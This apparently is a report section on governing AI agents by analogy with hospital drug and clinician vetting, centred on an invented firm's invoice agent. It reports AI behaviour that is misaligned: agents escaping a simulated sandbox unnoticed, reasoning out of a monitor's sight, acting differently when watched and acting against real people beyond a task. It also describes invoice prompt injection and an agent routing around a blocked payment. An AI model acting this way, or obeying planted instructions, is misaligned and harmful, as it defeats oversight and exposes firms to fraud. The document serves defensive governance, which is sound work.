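A total for the whole program would probably have hidden both failures. By the paper's figures, one algorithm accounts for 78 percent of about 10,400 weekly runs, while the one that lost its scans averages 29 a week. Likewise, the invented firm should count invoices by supplier. If a supplier that normally sends 100 a month appears to send none, the agent may be skipping that supplier's invoices because they are in a new format.

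The yearly review solved a harder problem, which was that an algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck kept failing. When it failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to do the work from scratch, compared with 19 when they could start from its output. Each failure looked different until the team examined a year of them together. Most involved images from a new kind of scanner, and the underlying cause was large images with thin slices. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and developed a new model.

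The team that built the algorithms reported all of this, without a comparison group. Its automatic checks are best at catching an algorithm that produces no output. To find output that is wrong but looks complete, Mayo still relies on people to review the results and file tickets.

People who notice harm in a hospital may not realize that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues explain that staff don't always know which of their tools use AI, that frequent updates can change the risks, and that people may blame an error on something else. Patients and families often spot harm early, but they rarely see the AI. The researchers drew on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, and found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI.

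### Models that are harder to monitor

A firm can also watch an agent while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says it is typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

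A monitor has less to read when a model can solve hard problems without writing out its steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

The institute also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex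 actions. The institute tested a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

Nobody would tell the invoice agent to escape its limits, but a forged invoice could contain hidden instructions to do so.

Researchers at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can increase the model's control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

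The firm should therefore rely mainly on evidence that the agent doesn't produce. For example, it can check a payment against the supplier's statement whether or not the agent recorded its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, so the firm should choose which payments to check only after the agent has prepared them.

### Checking 200 payments a month

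Suppose an employee other than the clerk who releases payments checks a random sample of 200 of the month's 2,000 prepared payments. The employee compares what the agent proposed with the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's confirmed bank details. An error counts even if a clerk corrected it before release. If the sample contains six or more errors, the firm investigates.

Let *p* be the agent's true error rate. If errors are independent, the probability of an investigation is 1 minus the probability of finding five errors or fewer:

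P(6 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 5

Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* payments from 200.

| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of an investigation in one month | Chance within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | Under 2% | About 3% |
| 2% | 4 | About 21% | About 38% |
| 3% | 6 | About 55% | About 80% |
| 5% | 10 | About 94% | Over 99% |

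If the committee accepted an error rate of up to 1 percent when it admitted the agent, an investigation is a false alarm when the agent's true error rate is 1 percent. At that error rate, the firm would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Investigating at five errors would catch a 3 percent error rate in 72 percent of months, but would raise the chance of a false alarm during the year to nearly half. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously.

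The monthly rule is poor at detecting an error rate that has only doubled. The firm can add a second rule, which is to investigate if six months of samples contain 20 or more errors in total. This rule would trigger an investigation about 2 percent of the time at an error rate of 1 percent, and about 82 percent of the time at an error rate of 2 percent.

All these figures assume that the checker finds every error in the sample. If the checker missed one error in five, the chance of detecting a 3 percent error rate in a given month would fall from about 55 to 35 percent. The firm can measure the checker's miss rate by planting errors, as it did for the clerks. Errors also cluster by supplier, so the monthly totals will vary more than the formula predicts.

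At five minutes a payment, the sample takes about 17 hours a month and costs about $670. It won't reliably find rare faults. A fault affecting one payment in 1,000 would occur about twice a month, and the sample would miss both cases four times out of five. The firm has to rely on suppliers' statements, payments the bank returns, and reports from clerks to catch these faults.

### Who receives reports, and when to suspend the agent

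According to Joyce and colleagues, Duke Health's existing form for reporting safety events has a flag for events that may involve AI. Staff therefore don't have to learn a second way to report. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the normal investigation of flagged events, along with the tool's clinical and technical owners. They also record near misses and pass severe events to the leaders of AI governance. A separate database holds other complaints, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day. The paper gives no results for the system, and one of its three authors works in Duke's AI governance program.

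In the invented firm, clerks could report payment problems on the existing form, with a box to tick if the agent prepared the payment. Each report should go at the same time to the sponsor, the technical owner and the independent reviewer under the head of risk. If only the sponsor received reports, a sponsor whose bonus depended on the agent could ignore them. The reviewer should also tell the clerk who filed the report the outcome, as Mayo does when it resolves a ticket.

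Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to set safety thresholds before a tool goes live, name the people who must act on them, and plan how staff will work if the tool is off.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had given them. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. By October 1, it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. A firm could likewise suspend only the risky part of an agent's work and state in advance what would end the suspension.

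For the invoice agent, the committee could set these rules.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to act outside its permissions, or a payment is missing from its log | The reviewer suspends its permission to release payments at once |
| The monthly sample contains ten or more errors | The same |
| The agent makes the same error three times with one supplier | A clerk releases all payments to that supplier |
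| The monthly sample contains six to nine errors, or a half-year's samples contain 20 | The reviewer investigates within five working days, and the agent keeps working |
| Invoices from a regular supplier fall to zero | The technical owner checks the connection that day |

Six errors don't trigger a suspension because a suspension would cost more than it saved. Clerks would have to release the 1,200 monthly payments under $500 that the agent now releases unaided, which would take 100 hours and cost $4,000 a month. At an error rate of 3 percent, 36 of these payments would be wrong. The firm would lose at most $4,500 on them after recovering three-quarters of the money, so clerks who caught half of the errors would save it at most $2,250. On these figures, a suspension would pay for itself only if the error rate were above about 5 percent. At that rate, the sample would contain ten errors on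 average.

This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that tries to exceed its permissions. Even if the access gateway blocked the attempt, the agent could be following a criminal's instructions, and its next attempt might succeed. The reviewer should be able to suspend the agent without waiting for a committee meeting or the sponsor's consent.

When a suspension starts, about 115 small payments will be waiting at the bank because of the two-day delay. The firm can still cancel them, but checking them all takes nearly ten hours, so the plan should name the people who will check them that day. Only the committee should be able to restore the permission, and only after investigators have reproduced the fault and the agent has passed the same test with the fix in place.

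## Version changes, replacements and withdrawal

A firm may fix a faulty agent by switching to a newer model, or the vendor may update or retire the model even if the agent works well. In either case, the firm ends up running something the committee didn't test. Hospitals have a similar problem when a pharmacist supplies a product other than the one the doctor ordered, and their rules depend on how alike the two products are.

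### How hospitals substitute one drug for another

A generic has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, in the same strength and dosage form. To show that the two are equivalent, the manufacturer usually gives both to volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks. It then calculates the ratio of the generic's average to the brand's for each measure. The FDA normally requires the 90 percent confidence interval for each ratio to lie entirely between 80 and 125 percent.

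A generic that delivers 20 percent less of the drug on average would fail this test, though people sometimes think it would pass. Part of the interval would lie below the 80 percent limit. Even an average of 95 percent fails if the study is so small that the interval runs from 78 to 116 percent. The manufacturer has to show that a large difference is unlikely, so a small study that happens to find no difference isn't enough.

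The committee reviews a biosimilar because biological drugs come from living cells, and a second manufacturer can't copy them exactly. Ciccarello and colleagues advise committees to check a biosimilar's approved uses, which may differ from those of the original or of other biosimilars. They also want committees to look closely at studies of patients who switched products during treatment. A hospital that lists both products has to set up its electronic record so that staff don't confuse them.

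In therapeutic interchange, the pharmacist supplies a different drug that should have a similar effect, such as one stomach-acid reducer in place of another. The hospital agrees on a protocol in advance, so the pharmacist doesn't have to call the doctor each time. The doctor can opt out for a particular patient. Ciccarello and colleagues note that the swap is illegal without prior authorization from the prescriber.

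### Shortages and removals

During a shortage, the committee names alternatives, but staff sometimes have to act before it can approve a plan. Ciccarello and colleagues accept this, but recommend a shortage update at every committee meeting so that members learn of all the changes.

A manufacturer or regulator can also force a change. Balendran and colleagues put drug recalls at more than 1,300 a year on average, although the FDA counts corrections as well as removals as recalls.

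When a hospital removes a drug from its formulary, other documents, such as treatment guidelines, may still recommend it, so staff have to update those too. The same problem arises when a firm withdraws an agent that other departments have built into their work.

### How vendors retire models

Developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the vendor's computers. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly one year after releasing it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. It is due to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.

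OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialized versions. It may give as little as two weeks for previews, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal compliance. GPT-5 and o3 will shut down on December 11, 2026, six months after the company announced their retirement.

How much notice a firm gets also depends on where it buys access. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts models, normally gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules. The firm should therefore put a minimum notice period in its contract with whoever supplies the invoice agent.

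Deprecation notices can contain mistakes. In 2026, a customer reposted a message from OpenAI, under the title *Deprecation notice*, that listed many coming shutdowns. The post includes a correction that one model was not being retired.

The best-known disruption came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences. Even if the critic is right, a newer model can do better on most tests and still cause disruption for the people who use it.

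The name "GPT-4o" also covered several versions. OpenAI will keep two dated versions available to developers until January 14, 2027, despite the February date in VentureBeat's headline. A firm that records only a model's name can't tell which date applies to the version it uses.

Automated work can stop when a model is withdrawn. Make, a platform for automating office tasks, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. For the invented firm, this would be a fairly safe kind of failure, since an agent that has stopped can't pay the wrong supplier. It would be harder to notice a problem if a new version ran smoothly but made different mistakes.

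### What kind of drug a new version resembles

Blood tests can establish that a generic is equivalent to the brand-name drug because both have the same active ingredient, so equal exposure should produce equal effects. A new model version has different internal parameters, and no single measurement predicts how it will perform on every task. The closest equivalent to a generic is the same version of a model from a different host, though the settings may differ.

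A new model version looks more like a biosimilar, since it belongs to the same family and serves the same purpose as the old one. But its vendor doesn't have to show that it has no clinically meaningful differences from the original, as the maker of a biosimilar does. Vendors usually release new versions because they do differ, and the difference can be large, as it was when Hyperscribe's developers updated its models.

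For most purposes, the firm should treat a new version of an agent the way a hospital treats a different drug in the same class. The committee can reuse its test cases and much of its earlier review, but nobody should switch to the new version without an agreed protocol. If the new version has new powers, such as the ability to write to suppliers, the firm should treat it as a new drug and review it in full.

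### Comparing versions on 1,000 invoices

Suppose the firm runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same 1,000 past invoices. Each version makes 10 errors, but only two errors are common to both.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 982 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 |

Both versions have a 1 percent error rate, but they differ on 16 invoices because the new version corrects eight of the old one's errors and makes eight new ones. A sponsor could truthfully tell the committee that accuracy hasn't changed, but clerks who have learned to watch for the old version's mistakes, perhaps on handwritten bills, may miss the new ones.

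The test also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the overall error rate. Let *b* be the number of invoices that only the new version got wrong, *c* the number that only the old version got wrong, and *n* the total. If errors are independent, the standard error of the change in the error rate is approximately:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √16 / 1,000 = 0.004

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a rise in the error rate from 1 to nearly 1.8 percent. At 2,000 invoices a month, that would mean about 16 more errors. If clerks caught none of them and each cost the firm $500 after recoveries, the loss would be close to $8,000 a month, about what the firm expects to save by using the agent.

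If the versions had shared eight of their ten errors, their results would have differed on only four invoices, and the interval would have shrunk to about plus or minus 0.4 points. The firm should therefore ask for the number of invoices on which the results differ, as well as the two averages.

Some disagreements may be chance variation, which the firm can measure by running the old version twice. The firm may not be able to reduce this variation much, because the newest version of Anthropic's API rejects the temperature setting, which developers used to control how random a model's output was. An agent that still sends the setting will get an error, so even an interface update needs a test.

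Suppose the committee would accept an increase in the error rate of up to 0.25 percentage points, or five more errors a month. Like the maker of a generic, the sponsor should have to show that the whole interval lies within the limit. At the same rate of disagreement, a test on 10,000 invoices would give an interval of plus or minus 0.25 points. An equally good new version would pass only about half the time, because chance would often make it look slightly worse. With 20,000 invoices, it would pass about 80 percent of the time.

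The past year's 24,000 invoices are enough for the test. Staff only have to check the invoices on which the two versions disagree, because errors that both make in the same way don't affect the difference between them. That would be about 320 of the 20,000, or 27 hours' work at five minutes each. The firm has to run the old version before the vendor retires it, and should save the results.

### Approving changes in advance

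After the replay, the firm would still want a six-week silent trial. With 60 days' notice of a retirement, that leaves only 18 days for the replay, any repairs and the committee's decision. A committee that meets monthly might not meet in time.

The FDA has a way to approve some changes before anyone makes them. Since a law passed in 2022, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

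1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It should be short and specific, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including what counts as a pass.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record it and leave the change out. The FDA updated the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

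In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, while keeping its ability to detect instability within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained software meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it. But if it can also predict instability, the manufacturer needs a new application to add this use. A new version of an agent may likewise have abilities nobody planned for, and passing the old test shouldn't give the sponsor permission to use them.

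Manufacturers have started to use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and the developers checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

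Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized principles for adopting them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

The idea fits an agent imperfectly. A manufacturer decides how to change its own device, but the invented firm doesn't know what the vendor will alter in the next model, so it can't describe the change in the detail the FDA expects. It can still specify the test in advance. Its plan for the invoice agent could read as follows.

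| Part of the plan | Rule for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | A newer version of the same vendor's model, with the same task, data, tools and permissions |
| Replay | 20,000 past invoices, with an interval that excludes an increase in errors of more than 0.25 percentage points |
| Silent trial | 3,000 current invoices, with no more errors than the committee allowed at admission and no attempt to exceed permissions |
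| First month of use | A clerk releases every payment |
| If the new version fails | The firm keeps the old version until it retires, then uses the approved substitute |

The plan leaves 4,000 of the year's invoices out of the replay so that the technical owner can use them to adjust the agent's instructions for the new model. Adjusting the instructions on the replayed invoices would make the test result look better than it should. The FDA likewise wants manufacturers to keep test data away from developers, and asks how they will prevent bias if they use the same data repeatedly.

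The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. The original matters because small losses add up. If each of four updates raised the error rate by 0.25 percentage points, each could pass a comparison with the version before it, even though the rate had risen from 1 to 2 percent overall. The firm can't rerun the original after it is retired, but it can compare the new version's results with the original's saved results on the same invoices.

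### Which changes need retesting

A plan for new model versions doesn't cover everything that could change. The firm could use the following rules for the invoice agent.

| Change | What the firm does | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model version from another host, or an update to the API | Checks the settings and replays 1,000 invoices | The technical owner |
| New wording in the instructions, with the same task | Replays 20,000 invoices | The independent reviewer |
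| A newer version of the model | Follows the change control plan | The independent reviewer |
| A model from another vendor | Carries out a shorter review, with the replay and the silent trial | The committee |
| A new task, tool, data source or permission | Carries out a full review | The committee |

The first row applies only if the old and new setups agree about as often as two runs of the old one do. If they disagree on many more invoices, something other than the host has changed, and the technical owner should treat the new setup as a new version.

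The firm should store its test cases and results on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard, along with a tool for building agents, to close on November 30, 2026. A customer who kept test cases only on that dashboard would have had to move them just as several models approached retirement.

### An approved substitute

Vendors give notice before retiring a model, but an outage or a contract dispute may come without warning. Hospitals prepare for drug shortages by choosing a substitute in advance and agreeing on when to use it, and a firm can do the same. The substitute for the invoice agent should run on another vendor's model, since one outage could affect two models from the same vendor. It also shouldn't depend on a preview model, which OpenAI advises against for critical work unless the customer can switch at short notice.

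The substitute must pass the same replay and silent trial as any other agent before the committee lists it. It could then process 100 invoices a month without anyone acting on its output. That is too few to estimate its error rate, but it would show whether the connections still work and whether the vendor has changed or retired the model.

The protocol could let the technical owner switch to the substitute for up to five working days if the main agent has been down for four hours. The substitute would only prepare payments, and a clerk would release them all. Clerks would check about 55 extra payments each working day, which would take four to five hours. The head of accounts could opt out, as a doctor can, and have clerks prepare the payments by hand. The technical owner would report each switch at the next committee meeting, and only the committee could extend it.

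### Withdrawing an agent that other work depends on

By the time the firm decides to withdraw the invoice agent, other departments may rely on it. Suppose the treasury department uses the agent's list of prepared payments to forecast the firm's cash, and a second agent uses the same list to tell suppliers when they will be paid. If the firm simply turned off the invoice agent, the list would be empty. The forecast would overstate the firm's cash, and the second agent might tell suppliers that the firm owed them nothing.

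For a planned withdrawal, the firm could take these steps:

1. The technical owner searches the access logs for every person and system that has read the agent's output in the past 13 months, so as to include work that happens only once a year.
2. The committee stops new uses of the agent and announces an end date.
3. Each department that relies on it names a replacement, which may be another agent, a clerk or nothing at all.
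4. The firm turns the agent off for one day at a quiet time of the month and sees what breaks.
5. On the end date, the technical owner cancels the agent's credentials and marks its entry as withdrawn.

If the agent is dangerous, the firm can't wait for all these steps. The reviewer should first suspend the agent's permission to release payments, and the technical owner should then look for work that depends on the agent. If the agent can still prepare payments safely, the treasury will keep getting its list in the meantime. If it can't, the technical owner should replace the list with an error message, because an empty list would look like a day with no bills.

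Withdrawal also makes it harder to investigate old mistakes. If the vendor retires a model in January and a supplier complains in March about a payment from November, the firm can't replay the invoice on the version that made the error. The firm should finish its open investigations before the retirement date and keep the agent's logs for as long as suppliers can dispute a payment. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again, but gives no date.

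## Where the comparison with drugs breaks down, and other ways to vet agents

Hospitals' rules for testing, restricting and replacing drugs carry over to AI agents fairly well. But unlike a drug, an agent acts on what it reads, deals with other agents, can take on almost any office task, and decides how to do it. These differences cause trouble at every step of the procedure. They also make an agent look more like an employee than a drug. For doctors, hospitals have a separate procedure that decides what each one may do.

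### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

A drug works the same way whatever someone writes in the patient's chart, but an AI agent might act differently depending on what it reads, because the model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text. Someone who controls a document can therefore write instructions into it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

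Criminals have begun to try prompt injection on accounts departments. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes fraudulent emails that Sublime Security observed on October 22. The emails, typically sent to financial controllers, carried invoices for about $88,000 and offered a discount that would soon expire. They also contained instructions that an email-reading agent could see but a person couldn't. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that another security company had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

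Neither incident shows how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

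The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger sending an invoice can't, so these rates may be too high for ordinary fraud. But a criminal can send many invoices. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one in 100 succeeded.

The rule of three can't put an upper bound on this risk, because a criminal will deliberately send invoices unlike the ones in the test.

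Medicine has a similar problem with bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics. A drug that did well in its trials can later fail for this reason, so hospitals track resistance and change their recommendations. But resistance usually takes years to spread, while an attacker can try a new wording within hours.

David C advises organizations to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. He favors a simple rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can ask for a payment but can't release one, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop the invented firm's agent from releasing any payment on its own, even one under $500.

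A looser version would let the agent release a payment if nothing in the invoice could affect where the money goes or how much the firm pays. The access gateway, not the agent, would take the account number from the supplier's record and the amount from the purchase order. A planted instruction might then make the firm pay a genuine supplier too early, but it couldn't send the money to a criminal. The committee should make this a condition of any permission to release payments.

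### Agents that interact, and firms that fail together

Two agents can cause a problem that neither would cause alone. Suppose a supplier's billing agent resends any bill still unpaid after ten days and gives it a new invoice number. If the purchase order covers several deliveries, the firm's agent could mistake the second copy for a new bill and prepare another payment, even if both agents had passed all their tests.

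A mistake at one step can also cause mistakes at later steps. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads one laboratory value, which leads unnoticed to a wrong diagnosis and then to a harmful recommendation. When a different agent handles each step, nobody may be responsible for the whole chain.

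Drugs interact too, and hospital software warns doctors about known combinations. Pharmacologists can predict many of these interactions, for example when the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs. Nobody has a comparable theory for agents, and the number of pairs grows from 190 for 20 agents to 44,850 for 300. A firm can narrow down which pairs to check by searching its registry for those in which one agent can change something the other reads. The invoice agent might have only two or three such partners, for example an agent that writes purchase orders. But the registry won't include suppliers' agents, so the payment system needs its own check for duplicate bills.

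Many firms using the same model is a harder problem. Suppose 1,000 firms run agents on one model, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are unrelated, about ten firms have one each month. If they all come from one flaw, most months pass without any failure, but about once every eight years all 1,000 firms have one at the same time. A committee at any one firm would see the same 1 percent risk in both cases, but the second would be much worse for banks and suppliers.

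Hospitals have had shared failures too, as in 2008, when contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, harmed patients at many American hospitals. An AI vendor can fix a flaw for all its customers overnight, which no drug company can do. But no regulator seems to collect reports about accounting agents as the FDA does about drugs, so it may take longer for anyone to notice that many firms have the same problem.

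The invented firm has an approved substitute on another vendor's model, which should let it keep processing invoices during an outage. The substitute offers less protection against attackers, because in the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so the reviewer should ask for attack results on both models rather than infer them from other benchmarks.

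### An agent has no fixed indication

The firm lists its agents by task, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. But the underlying model is general-purpose, and it's unclear how well a test on one task predicts performance on another.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that a clinical AI's success in one situation is minimal evidence that it will succeed in another. They describe competence along eight dimensions, including the patient's condition, the care setting, the task and how much authority the system has, which together give billions of combinations. They cite analyses of radiology AI in which fewer than 6 percent of externally validated models kept their original performance.

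This goes too far, because the number of combinations doesn't show how much they differ. Duke's sepsis model worked well in another health system, and an agent that reads dollar invoices accurately can probably read ones in euros. The radiology figures are still a good reason to check whether performance carries over.

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, for conditions the regulator never approved them to treat, but a doctor has to make that choice for a particular patient. An employee can give an agent a new job by typing a sentence, and the agent may then do it 500 times before anyone else finds out. The firm should therefore limit the agent's access to the data and tools its listed task requires, since wording alone won't keep the agent to that task.

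### An agent chooses how to reach a goal

Unlike a drug, an agent has a goal, in the practical sense that it tries different steps until the task is done. Obstacles can lead it to steps nobody planned, and a reviewer can't list them all in advance. For example, if the access gateway blocks a payment, the invoice agent might match the bill to a different purchase order or pass it to another agent with a higher limit.

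Balendran and colleagues point out that drugs can be black boxes too. Scientists still don't fully understand how some widely prescribed drugs work, and some turned out to work differently than everyone had thought. But a trial can show that a drug works without showing why, which is a good answer to anyone who would reject an agent just because nobody can explain its reasoning.

A drug trial is informative because the drug will work in much the same way in the next patient, but an agent may change its method when it meets an obstacle that the test didn't include or when it recognizes that it is being tested.

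*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) suggests separating planning from permission. The agent proposes a next step, and separate software determines whether the step may go ahead, what evidence it needs and when a clinician must intervene. Autonomy is then a permission that an organization can limit and take back, rather than a lasting property of the model. For the invoice agent, limits on results are more useful than rules about how it works, because a daily cap on payments to each supplier applies however the agent arranges the payments.

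### How hospitals vet clinicians

Hospitals have long experience with workers who choose their own methods. An American doctor needs a state license, but the license covers most of medicine, so each hospital decides what the doctor may do there. The hospital first checks the doctor's license, training and record, a process called credentialing. It then grants privileges for particular kinds of work, such as sedating patients.

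The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* requires the hospital to evaluate how a clinician performs under every new privilege, starting on the day it grants the privilege. No clinician is exempt because of experience, board certification or reputation. The evidence must include work at that hospital, and results from elsewhere can only supplement it. *One-Size-Fits All*, an account of a telemedicine program, describes a simple version in which a senior doctor reviews a set number of each clinician's encounters.

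After this first period, the hospital reviews each clinician's data at least every 12 months and decides whether to continue, limit or revoke each privilege (Joint Commission, *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*). Privileges expire after two or three years unless the hospital renews them. Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) adds that colleagues' recommendations are part of the process and that clinicians who lose a privilege can have a hearing and an appeal.

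Close checking therefore starts with the first patient, whereas the planned evaluation of a new drug comes 6 to 12 months after admission. Early checking suits an agent better because an agent can do a lot of damage in six months.

But many hospitals don't follow the rules. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the accreditor cited medical-staff problems in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025. Some of these problems, such as incomplete patient histories, were unrelated to credentialing, but five of the ten most common findings concerned how hospitals evaluate clinicians. Some hospitals had no record of reviewing new clinicians' work. Others judged every specialty on the same generic data, such as length of stay and completed records. Contracted radiologists sometimes worked without privileges.

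A firm can avoid the last problem, because an agent can't release a payment without the right permission. But the firm could easily repeat the mistake of using generic data, such as a dashboard that shows how many invoices the agent processes per hour but not whether it pays the right people.

Review can also change behavior for the worse. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of physicians, 62 percent reported that hospitals applied the process inconsistently, and 57 percent reported avoiding complex cases. Physicians with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. An agent's sponsor, like a physician, has a career to protect, and might send the hardest invoices to clerks to keep the agent's record clean. The reviewer should count the invoices the agent never receives as well as those it gets wrong.

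### Proposals to license clinical AI

Several recent proposals would apply this system to AI. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) responds to the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval. It notes that the FDA has mostly cleared AI tools for narrow tasks, while language models can perform many different ones.

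They would first take the equivalent of board exams, then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each hospital's AI committee would then decide which privileges to grant within the license, and could revoke those privileges. A public database would list models that regulators had disciplined. Firms today have no database of agents comparable to the national data bank that hospitals use to look up doctors.

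Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a more specific proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. A system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients under review and receive a license for one or two years, limited to a defined job in a defined setting. Bergman told Penn LDI that federal review of models happens at the wrong level, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." His point supports listing agents by task and place.

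The exam is the weakest part of the idea. A person who passes has usually spent years with patients. Language models have also passed, but Safavi-Naini and colleagues note that the models' scores haven't translated into reliable clinical work. The supervised period would provide much better evidence than the exam.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the first proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a clever thought experiment. But they expect that some central regulation would still be necessary, doubt whether medical boards could build up the expertise, and call responsibility for errors "a thorny question."

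Two model bills for American states would go further. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts legislation, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of health care provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license systems by role and by the seriousness of the condition. It also states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents, and it is fair to worry that any licensing board made up of doctors would do so.

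### Credentialing the invoice agent

No outside body licenses invoice agents, so the firm could copy only the hospital's part of the system. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) offers a useful starting question: what evidence is enough for the next level of action? The firm would ask this separately about each action the agent would take, which would change some of its decisions.

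| Decision | Formulary review | Credentialing |
|---|---|---|
| A second invoice agent, as good as the first but more expensive | Refuse it, because the list already has an equivalent | Approve it, because it is competent |
| What an approval covers | One entry with restrictions | Separate privileges for preparing payments, releasing small ones and handling foreign invoices |
| When the planned check of real use happens | In the fifth month | From the first payment under each privilege |
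| A good record at another firm | Counts as evidence | Supplements the firm's own results but can't replace them |
| Foreign invoices, with few test cases | Admit them if the overall error rate is low enough | Withhold them until the agent has its own record |
| Clerks who use the agent | Must have training | Must show they can spot its known mistakes |

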